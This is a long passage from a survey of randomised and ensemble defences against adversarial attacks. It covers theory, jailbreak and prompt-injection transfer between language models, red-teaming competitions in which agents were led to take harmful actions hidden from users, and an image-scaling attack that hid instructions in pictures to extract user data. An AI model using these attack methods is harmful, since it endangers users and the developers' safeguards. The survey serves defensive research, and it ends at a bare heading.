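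### The case for randomness

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies a two-class version of the game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty that grows either with the share of inputs altered or with the average distance they move. It proves that this game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of one classifier and one attack in which each is the best reply to the other. The best attack moves inputs near the decision boundary to the other side. The best reply relabels the region where they land, which creates a new boundary for the attacker to exploit.

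A second theorem shows how to improve on any deterministic classifier h₁ by mixing it with another classifier, h₂. Here h₂ is the best classifier for data altered by the best attack on h₁. A mixture that uses h₁ with a high enough probability, and h₂ otherwise, has a strictly lower adversarial risk than h₁ alone, with the attacker's penalty included in the score.

In the team's illustration, an attacker can defeat the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training blocks five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, leaving seven. With an even mixture, six of the original attacks and three new ones each work only half the time, so the expected number of successful attacks is 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

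The theorem assumes that the attacker does not randomise, and it does not give the size of the gain. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) removes the penalty and lets both sides randomise. It proves that the lowest risk the defender can guarantee then equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee, so the game always has at least an approximate equilibrium.

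In one example, the data lie on a line. Half of the inputs are at 0 and have the label −1. The rest have the label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −0.5, and the other only to the right of 0.5. An attacker can make either classifier wrong on every input. If the defender picks one of the two at random, the attacker has to move each input at 0 either left or right, and each move fools only one classifier. The risk falls from 100% to 75%.

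Pinot and colleagues used their theorem to design a method called boosted adversarial training (BAT). The first network receives adversarial training, and the second receives ordinary training on attacks made against the first. The team used the second network for 20% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, the pair reached 55% robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40% and 26%.

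### An attack on one member at a time

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used expectation over transformation, the gradient averaging described earlier, to bypass a defence that randomly resized and padded pictures. Pinot and colleagues applied the same method to their pair of networks, and could calculate the average exactly because there were only two.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that following the members' average gradient can miss successful attacks on a randomised ensemble. Suppose two linear members have margin m and gradients at right angles, and the ℓ2 budget is 1.2m. Moving an input 1.2m against one member's gradient fools that member, so the attack succeeds half the time. Moving it the same distance against the average of the two gradients lowers each score by only 1.2m/√2 = 0.85m, which fools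 neither member.

Their own attack, ARC, targets the members in turn:

1. Start with the member that the defender draws most often.
2. Use its gradients to estimate the nearest decision boundary and the direction towards it.
3. Add a step in that direction to the current perturbation, and scale the result to fit the limit.
4. Keep the change if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise, then move on to the next member.
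5. Repeat the round, for 20 rounds in the CIFAR-10 tests.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear members and two classes, ARC always finds an attack that fools at least one member if such an attack exists and all the members classified the original input correctly. They trained their own BAT pair and tested it alongside three published DVERGE networks, drawn with equal probability. All the networks were ResNet-20s, and ε was 8/255.

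| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy under ARC |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 45.66% | 42.36% |
| BAT pair, random choice | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| DVERGE trio, random choice | 43.36% | 14.88% |

Under ARC, the pair is less than two points worse than the single network, so adding the second network gives no benefit. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the pair is about five points worse, but they compare its 40.71% with the single network's 45.66%, and those figures come from different attacks.

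That second network had no robust accuracy of its own. It resisted attacks made on the first network, which seems to have been enough to make PGD less effective against the pair. Under ARC, the best policy was never to use the second network. An earlier warning sign was that giving PGD ten random restarts slightly raised the pair's measured accuracy, from 62.80% to 62.95%. The extra restarts found inputs with a higher average loss, but these fooled the two networks less often.

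The DVERGE result also shows that low transfer seldom creates a matching-pennies situation. Attacks made on one of the three networks usually failed on the others. But ARC still reduced the ensemble's robust accuracy to 14.88%, which means an average of only 0.45 correct members out of three.

### Limits on the gain

In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) work out exactly when a random draw between two members helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the members' adversarial risks. Let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member, but cannot fool both with one perturbation. The draw beats the better member if and only if

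P > |η₁ − η₂|

The best probabilities are then one half each, and the risk is

(η₁ + η₂ − P) / 2

If both members have a risk of 50% and P is 10%, choosing between them at random lowers the risk to 45%. The BAT pair was unlikely to meet the condition. With member risks of about 58% and 100%, it needed a P above 42%.

For more members, sort the risks so that η₁ is the lowest. No choice of probabilities can bring the ensemble's risk below the smallest of

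η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3, …

To reach this limit, the defender needs members that the attacker can fool only one at a time. Random choice is also guaranteed to be no worse than the worst member, while averaging the outputs is not. Suppose an attacker can fool each of three members on a different third of the inputs. Random choice has a risk of 33%, but if the fooled member is always confident enough to outweigh the other two, the average fails on every input.

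Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a training method, BARRE. It begins with one adversarially trained network. Each new network starts as a copy of the last one and trains on attacks against the whole randomised ensemble, including itself. During this training, the method regularly recalculates the probability of choosing each network.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, five ResNet-20s trained with BARRE had 47.35% robust accuracy under ARC, compared with 41.99% for the network they started from. Five networks adversarially trained separately from different random starts reached 45.77%, so most of the gain did not require BARRE. Dbouk and Shanbhag's earlier test of separately trained networks found a smaller gain, with eight of them improving robust accuracy by less than three points under an ℓ2 budget.

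BARRE's clearest advantage is that it needs little computation per input. Four of its networks scored 46.44%, while a deterministic ensemble of four trained with MRBoost scored 46.34% and used four times the computation. In theory, five networks that each had the first network's risk of 58% could lower the ensemble's risk to about 12%, but BARRE's actual risk was about 53%. An attacker with unlimited tries would also remove the gain, because the ensemble could then score no higher than the first network's 41.99%.

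### When a deterministic classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues express the benefit of randomness as a single quantity, the matching penny gap. For a given input, add up the probabilities of all the members that the attacker can fool separately. Then subtract the largest total that one perturbation can fool. The gap is the difference, and

risk of the random draw = average risk of the members − average gap

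If an attacker can fool any one of three equally likely members but never two together, the gap is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. If the attacker can fool any two together but never all three, the gap is 1/3.

A positive gap can make a random draw better than every member, but for problems with two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the random draw. Such a classifier adds up the members' votes, weighted by each member's probability of being drawn, and compares the total with a suitable threshold.

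To see why, suppose an attack fools two of the ensemble's three members. Suppose also that half of the inputs are malicious and half are harmless, and that the attacker can alter both kinds.

| Rule for flagging an input | Errors on malicious inputs | Errors on harmless inputs | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A randomly drawn member flags it | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| At least one member flags it | 0% | 100% | 50% |
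| At least two members flag it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All three members flag it | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The error rates of the three fixed rules average 67%, the same as the random draw. The two are always equal when there are two classes, because drawing a member at random is the same as drawing a threshold at random, so at least one threshold must do as well as the average. In many security systems the attacker alters only malicious inputs. Flagging an input whenever any member flags it would then stop all of these attacks, but it would also raise more false alarms.

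The same construction improves on the random draw in the example from Meunier and colleagues. If the system answers +1 only when both classifiers do, it always answers −1 and is wrong on 50% of the inputs, compared with 75% for the random draw.

These results are consistent with those of Pinot and colleagues, who compare a mixture with the classifier it started from, whereas Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compare it with a new classifier built from the mixture. Random choice can still help when all the available models are of a restricted type. In an example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the best linear classifier has a risk of 1/3, while choosing between two linear classifiers with equal probability has a risk of 1/4. A deterministic classifier can match that lower risk, but it is not linear. For classifiers that add random noise to their inputs, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024)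 gives a general way to remove the randomness while keeping their performance.

With three classes, a random draw can beat every deterministic classifier. Suppose pictures of a cat, a dog and a fox are equally common, and each pair has its own blurred picture that the attacker can make from either animal. A deterministic classifier must give each blur one label, so at least two of the three animals are vulnerable and its risk is at least 2/3.

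With two members, the first could answer a blur of cat and dog, dog and fox, or fox and cat with the first animal named, and the second member with the second. An attacker can fool either member on every picture, but never both at once, so choosing between them with equal probability gives a risk of 1/2, the lowest that Dbouk and Shanbhag's limit allows for two such members. Most theory has covered only two classes. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025), Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues use graph theory to study problems with more than two classes, and conclude that randomness can play a crucial role in them.

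### Replacing the models over time

A moving-target defence changes the models themselves, whether or not it also varies which one is used. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes a pool of networks that detect falsified measurements. The operator periodically renews the pool, so what an attacker has learnt about the networks' parameters goes out of date. This is most useful against an attacker who probes the system slowly or has stolen an old copy of a model.

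*MorphStrata* (2026) applies the idea to time-series forecasting. It changes randomly selected blocks of one transformer to produce a varied set of "student" models. On the AEP dataset at ε = 0.5, its forecasting error was up to 24.11% lower than a fixed model's under a one-step attack, and up to 97.97% lower (about one-fiftieth of the fixed model's error) under a many-step attack.

A many-step attack may fit the fixed model more closely and so lose more of its effect when a different model handles the input. Both attacks follow the gradient of a single loss, so good results against them do not show how well a pool would resist a search like ARC. Creating the students this way added less than 1% to the training time of Morphence, an earlier moving-target method.

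Replacing a model does not help much if its successor has the same weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested the simplest kind of replacement, retraining the detector with a new random seed. Adversarial inputs made on one such model transferred to another. An attacker who trained several models and attacked them together needed smaller changes and succeeded almost as often as a direct attack on the target. The attacker therefore doesn't need the current parameters, only enough knowledge of the data and training method to produce similar models.

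An attacker who knows every model in the current pool can search for the perturbation that fools the most of them. The attacker still doesn't know which model will be drawn, but this protects only those inputs on which no single perturbation fools every model. If the system runs one model at a time and the attacker knows which, this protection is lost until the system switches models. Replacing the models in the pool forces the attacker to repeat the search if the new ones are fooled by different inputs. It also gives a patient attacker more tries, since an input that fails against today's models may succeed against their replacements.

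## Whether attacks carry over between language models

Language models face two main kinds of adversarial input. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page, in an attempt to get the model to follow them. If attacks on one language model seldom worked on another, a second model could catch attacks that the first one missed.

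### What changes with text

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only swap one token for another, so gradients are a rougher guide for text than for images. Attacks on text also usually have no perturbation budget, because a prompt can be almost any length and doesn't have to resemble an original.

Some attacks are strings of characters that mean nothing to a person. Others are readable text that works because of what it says, for example by giving the model a role to play. Readable attacks exploit the ability to follow instructions, which every useful language model has, so they might transfer between models for reasons unrelated to the fragile patterns that image classifiers share.

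Researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, decide whether an attack on a language model succeeded, because a page of text can't be checked against a correct label as an image classifier's answer can. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that weak judges often count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. Such judges substantially overstate transfer. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), an automatic judge put the average success rate of a set of jailbreaks at 52.8%, but a check against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%.

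Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Angell and colleagues therefore took ten responses to each prompt and scored each response from 0 to 1 for how useful it would be for causing harm. They defined a prompt's strength as the average of the ten scores and its success as the highest, which matters more when an attacker can keep trying. For example, a prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9.

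### Meaningless strings

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues gave the first well-known evidence that automatically generated attacks transfer between language models. They generated attacks using small open models as surrogates, then tested them on commercial systems. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. They suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because one of the surrogates, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

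Later work found transfer much less reliable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested the same method on 13 open models and measured how far the attack string raised the rate of harmful answers. Developers had trained six of the models for safety using preference optimisation, which relies on comparisons between better and worse answers. On those six, the average increase was close to zero. The strings did transfer to some of the other models, which had only been fine-tuned on example answers.

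Meade and colleagues got similar rates when they repeated part of the original experiment on the same open models. They attribute their different conclusion to their wider choice of targets.

Attacks did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. However, strings optimised directly on the larger version raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points, so the result does not establish whether small differences between models would stop a stronger attack. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that prompts of this kind do transfer, even when the attacker optimises them on one model and one request.

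More recent figures fall between these extremes. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and tested them on smaller models. The average success rate was 41% across four other Qwen models and 35% across four Llama models. Rates varied more than this among the Llama models alone, from 24% to 50%. Switching to a different model family therefore gave little protection in this test, and *JailBound* does not claim that family similarity explains the rates.

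In the same study, systems from OpenAI and Anthropic were among the hardest to attack, and Google's Gemini models were in between. Commercial systems are difficult to compare with open models because their developers may have added filters or blocked known attacks, as Meade and colleagues point out. A low transfer rate may be due to the filters rather than the model.

### Images that attack vision-language models

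A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. Most open ones join a vision encoder to a language model through a small network called a projector, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Since attacks transfer between image classifiers, and at least sometimes between language models, one might expect an altered picture to work on many vision-language models.

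Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether images optimised to jailbreak one model also jailbreak others, using more than 40 open models. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, across many harmful requests, but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. Images optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on models outside the group.

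The team then looked for models similar enough for transfer to occur. Four models started from identical parameters, and three of them had additional training data. A picture made on the first model raised a score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% without the attack to about 87.5% on that model and 40–60% on the other three. Further training on the same data also weakened transfer. A picture made on a model after one pass through the data had little effect on it after three passes. Using eight very similar models as surrogates brought the score close to its maximum on most targets, but the attack failed completely on one, which differed only in that its developers had first trained the projector separately.

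Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on the input can transfer between models because models trained on similar data compute similar functions of the input. They propose that attacks on a model's internal representation usually cannot transfer because each model arranges its representation differently.

Their simplest example has two networks that always give the same output. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w is a list of weights. The second has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so any change to x affects both outputs equally. If an attacker instead adds the same δ to each representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ).

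If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first network, the second suffers a fraction of the damage equal to the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. For a representation of H numbers, the average size of that fraction is about

√( 2 / (πH) )

With H = 4,096, this is about 1.2%, and half the time the change moves the second network's output away from what the attacker wants. A representation attack built for one network can therefore have almost no effect on another, even if the two behave identically on every input.

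The experiments mostly fit this account. Attacks on the pixels transferred between ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, but attacks on inner layers seldom did. Attacks on the numerical vectors that stand for a language model's tokens transferred between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model but failed on independently developed models. The average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for the independent models.

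To explain why image attacks failed to transfer, Gupta and colleagues treat text as the real input of a vision-language model and an image as a disturbance of its internal state. Text attacks developed on two vision-language models transferred to others with success rates from 0% to 100%, and seemed to work better on models built around the same language model. Attacks on the projector's output, rather than on the image, also transferred, which suggests that the projector had stopped the image attacks from transferring.

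The theory's weak point is the idea that a picture is not an input. Both models receive the same pixels, so by the team's own definition an altered picture is an attack on the input. The theory therefore predicts that such attacks will fail to carry over only if the models compute different functions of unusual pictures, and it does not explain why they would. The team also tested only models with a separate vision encoder and projector, and it calls its similarity measures heuristic.

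### What predicts transfer

Angell and colleagues compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 known types of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests and ran all 10,329 resulting prompts on every model.

To measure similarity, they fed each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 others it represented as closest to each one. If G₁ and G₂ are the two models' sets of neighbouring pairs, their similarity is

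|G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

The measure is 1 if two models share every neighbour and 0 if they share none. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbours out of 100. The measure uses only harmless prompts, so a designer can apply it without running any attacks.

A jailbreak was more likely to work on a second model the stronger it was on the first and the more similar the two models were. In highly similar pairs, strong jailbreaks on one model consistently tended to break the other. Results varied among dissimilar pairs, some of which shared weaknesses just as much. Similarity is therefore useful for rejecting pairs of ensemble members, but not for deciding which pairs to trust. Training a surrogate on the target's harmless answers raised both similarity and transfer, which suggests that greater similarity causes more transfer.

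Chang and colleagues asked which parts of a model's development determine which jailbreaks work on it. They did three separate training runs on each of 25 collections of training data, then applied the same safety training twice, separately, to the model from each run. This produced 150 models of one billion parameters. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The table compares pairs of models by what they have in common. For the 10% of prompts that most often broke the first model, the last column gives their success rate on the second model relative to their success rate on the first.

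| Shared by the two models | Correlation of success rates across prompts | Relative success of the first model's most effective prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial training run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| Training data only | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% |

Two copies of one base model with separate safety training are vulnerable to almost the same attacks. A new training run, even on the same data, clearly changes which attacks work, and changing the data as well adds little. Repeating a run with the same random seed on different hardware had nearly as much effect as using a new seed. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the most successful on one model was also the most successful on a model from a new run in only 27% of pairs.

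For a defender, however, the last column matters more than the paper's title. The prompts that work best on one model work more than nine-tenths as often on a model trained on different data in a different run. The runs differ mostly in which attack ranks first, and much less in whether the strong attacks work at all. All 150 models had the same basic architecture and were far smaller than commercial ones, so larger or more varied models may differ more.

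### Results from public competitions

Public competitions, in which people write the attacks themselves, test readable prompts better than an automated search does. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models acting as agents, which could use tools such as a shop or a medical database. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour.

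The organisers reran selected attacks on other models. Attacks that had broken the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones. Models from the same developer, such as two versions of Claude Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar weaknesses. With one attempt per behaviour, attacks broke a model on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attempts, they broke most models on nearly all behaviours.

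A later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covered only prompt injections. It collected 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. A program could check most of the actions, so the results depended less on a judge's opinion. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

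The team reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts, depending on which other model they were tried on. Attacks do not always work again even on their original target, though in the Claude and GPT families such reruns succeeded at least half of the time. The attacks on Opus therefore seem to have worked about as well on other developers' models as attacks usually do when rerun on their original targets.

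Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. Those that broke Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome thorough safety training exploits a weakness in how all these models follow instructions, while simpler attacks rely on faults that better training removes. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models.

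These rates may overstate natural transfer, because participants could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it to another. A few skilled people also contributed a large share of the successes, and 44 attacks is a small sample. The models date from 2025, but the competition has held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Several models voting

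Language models can vote on a decision, such as whether to answer a request or whether an agent should send a payment. Voting on the text of an answer is harder, because two good answers to the same question may have no sentence in common. One model can instead write the answer while the others only approve or block it.

The strictest rule blocks a request if any member of the ensemble flags it. A second member then helps only if it stops attacks that get past the first. If each member alone lets through 10% of attacks, and 60% of those that get past the first also get past the second, then 6% get past both. Adding the second member would therefore reduce successful attacks by 40%.

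The prompt-injection competition allows a rough estimate for real models. If Claude Opus 4.5 were paired with any other model that took part, and the agent acted only when both agreed, the second model would have blocked between 19% and 56% of the attacks that had once broken Opus. The same rule would have blocked all the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, but Opus alone would have done that. Most of the protection comes from having one strong member. A majority vote could even lose this protection, since two weak members can outvote a strong one.

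The strict rule also refuses more harmless requests. If each of three members wrongly refuses 2% of them, the group refuses between 2% and 6%, depending on how often the members make the same mistake. A majority vote wrongly refuses at most 3%, but an attacker has to fool only two members. Under either rule, all three models must process every request, unless the system consults the other two only for risky actions.

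These estimates use attacks made on one model at a time, but an adaptive attacker would target the whole group. In the nearest test of this, Schaeffer and colleagues found that breaking eight vision-language models with one picture took about as many steps as breaking a single model, even though pictures made on one model had almost never worked on another. The attack broke every member, so no aggregation rule would have protected the group. As with image classifiers, low transfer did not mean that a joint attack would fail.

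Joint attacks on text may be harder to automate. Meade and colleagues could not combine some model families in a single search because those models split text into tokens differently. Mixing such families therefore blocks that method, but it would not stop people who write attacks in ordinary language or an automated search that needs no gradients.

Neither competition tested a vote among models, nor did Angell, Chang or their colleagues. Their results show how often one model fails where another does, but not whether a mixed-family group resists an adaptive attack better than a same-family group, or how many harmless requests each would refuse. A useful comparison would give both groups the same computing budget and rate of false refusals, and would also test the strongest member on its own.

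Maintaining defences for several models may take less work than tuning them for each model separately. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) examined defences that add refusal examples or similar material to the prompt, and found that tuning them on a few representative models gave most of the benefit of tuning them for every model.

### Classifiers before and after the model

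A developer can also add a separate classifier that checks each request before it reaches the model, and another that checks each answer before it reaches the user. Angell and colleagues recommend this approach but did not test it. They favour it because a developer can audit and update a classifier without retraining the main model, and because the classifier does not have to balance safety against helpfulness.

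Classifiers differ from the main model in their task as well as their parameters. To get past both an input classifier and an output classifier, an attacker needs a request that the input classifier labels harmless and that makes the model give a harmful answer the output classifier also labels harmless. That is probably harder than making two chatbots fail in the same way. But the three image detectors that He and colleagues broke also had different designs, and a search aimed at all of them needed only slightly larger changes to the images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

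Output classifiers may also work less well on unfamiliar models. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) trained detectors on the answers of one model and tested them on those of others. The detectors carried over better within related families than between distant ones. Detectors trained on DistilGPT-2, a small model, scored between 0.62 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer who mixes model families for diversity may therefore weaken a shared output classifier, and should train it on answers from every family.

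Transfer can even help the defender. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) proposes using small draft models to safeguard a large one. If a jailbreak aimed at the large model also breaks a small one, the small model's harmful answer can serve as a warning. This safeguard depends on the models sharing weaknesses, which would make a vote among them less reliable.

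When attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. It will block more than ten harmless requests for every harmful one it blocks. Adding a second classifier with the same error rate could nearly double the number of harmless requests blocked. A classifier much smaller than the main model adds little computation, but checking a complete answer before showing it makes the user wait.

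## Single points of failure that diverse models share

If several models depend on one output classifier and it misses a harmful answer, varying the models does not help. A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone brings down the whole system. In a common-cause failure, several components fail at once because of something they share. An ensemble can have both problems even if its members have different architectures, developers and training methods.

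### What a shared cause costs

Suppose that each of three members fails on 10% of inputs, and that a fifth of those failures come from a shared cause that makes every member fail together. The shared cause then acts on 2% of inputs. On the remaining 98%, the members fail independently, each with probability 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082. All three fail with probability

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

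If all the failures were independent, the probability that all three members fail would be 0.001. A shared cause behind only a fifth of each member's failures makes this about twenty times as likely.

| Members | Majority fails, all failures independent | Majority fails, a fifth shared | All fail, all failures independent | All fail, a fifth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 2.05% |
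| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.001% | 2.00% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.00001% | 2.00% |

Extra members cannot bring either failure rate below 2%. To go lower, the designer has to remove the shared cause or make it rarer.

These rates apply only to inputs that arrive at random. An attacker who knows what makes the models fail together may be able to trigger that failure on every input.

### Programs that failed together

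Software engineers tested the assumption of independent failure long before anyone built ensembles against adversarial inputs. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways similarly turned signals red when two programs disagreed.

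The idea of redundancy came from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that software does not automatically get the same benefit, because it fails from design faults. Duplicate hardware can also share a design fault. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

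Knight and Leveson's experiment used 27 programs, nine by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

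Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

The common faults examined in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching does not explain the result. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Classifiers trained on similar data likewise tend to learn the same fragile features.

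Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one.

### The dispute over the result

The critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the student programmers had followed no strict development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own study of six programs in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

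Around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' studies that reported failure rates. The students had also tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests. On the 82 faults, Knight and Leveson objected that counting identical faults does not measure independence, since programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input. They added that the critics' specification had prescribed the algorithms in so much detail that the six designs were practically the same.

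The strongest reply to the critics was a replication by a NASA group that included Kelly. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities, written using a method close to the one the critics recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, it reached the same conclusion. This account comes from one side of the dispute, and *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later paper by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still described fault correlation as "a debatable topic".

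Knight and Leveson claimed only that the failures in their experiment were not independent, not that N-version programming was useless. They worried that safety calculations for aircraft might assume independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify that assumption at the reliability such systems need. American regulators interpret this reliability as at most one failure in a billion hours, and a billion hours of testing is over 100,000 years.

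### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Combinations of five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, and 48 of them passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

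By that ratio, the AI-written programs were less correlated than the students' programs, but the results for majority voting suggest otherwise. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. Voting therefore removed about two thirds of the failures, compared with more than 90% in 1986.

The two measures differ because the AI-written programs failed together on fewer inputs, but far more of them failed at once on those inputs. A vote of three can fail only on inputs where at least two programs fail. The AI-written programs had 429 such inputs, and an average trio failed on 131 of them, or 31%. An average trio of the students' programs failed on about 3% of theirs.

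Failure rates also varied widely around the average. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed in the test. A designer who could identify a good trio in advance would do much better than one who picked at random.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The models probably learnt from much of the same code, which may also have contributed. Both experiments measured how often programs failed together without an attacker, so they don't measure how easily an attacker could cause shared failures.

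### Preprocessing

In a machine-learning system, the earliest shared part is often the code that prepares the input. Most image models accept only one size of picture, such as 224 × 224 pixels, so the system has to shrink anything larger. Common methods of shrinking ignore most of the original pixels. For example, a system that shrinks a picture from 2,240 pixels square to 224, and calculates each new pixel from four old ones, uses at most 200,704 of about 5 million pixels, or 4%. An attacker who alters only those pixels can make the small picture completely different from the large one.

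An image-scaling attack does not depend on any weakness in the classifier. If a picture of a cat shrinks to a picture of a dog, even a perfect classifier will output "dog". A person who checks the original at full size will see nothing wrong.

Xiao and colleagues discovered the image-scaling attack in 2017, and it has since worked on commercial systems. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) that it hid instructions in images so that the text became readable only after the system shrank the picture. This let the company extract users' data from systems including Google's Gemini command-line tool. Google's Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant were also vulnerable, as was Genspark, another company's AI product.

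If one resizer feeds every member of an ensemble, their diversity does not protect against an image-scaling attack, because they all receive the same substituted picture. Giving each member its own resizer may help. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) shows that one image can turn into two completely different pictures when resized to two different sizes. An attack prepared for one size may therefore fail at another, and the members would then disagree.

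That protection has limits. The same demonstration suggests that an attacker who knows both sizes may be able to control what appears at each. Different developers may also happen to use the same resizing code. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), the framework Caffe uses the OpenCV library, PyTorch uses Pillow, and TensorFlow has its own resizing code. A resizer that uses every original pixel removes the problem more directly than a second model does.

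### A common pretrained encoder

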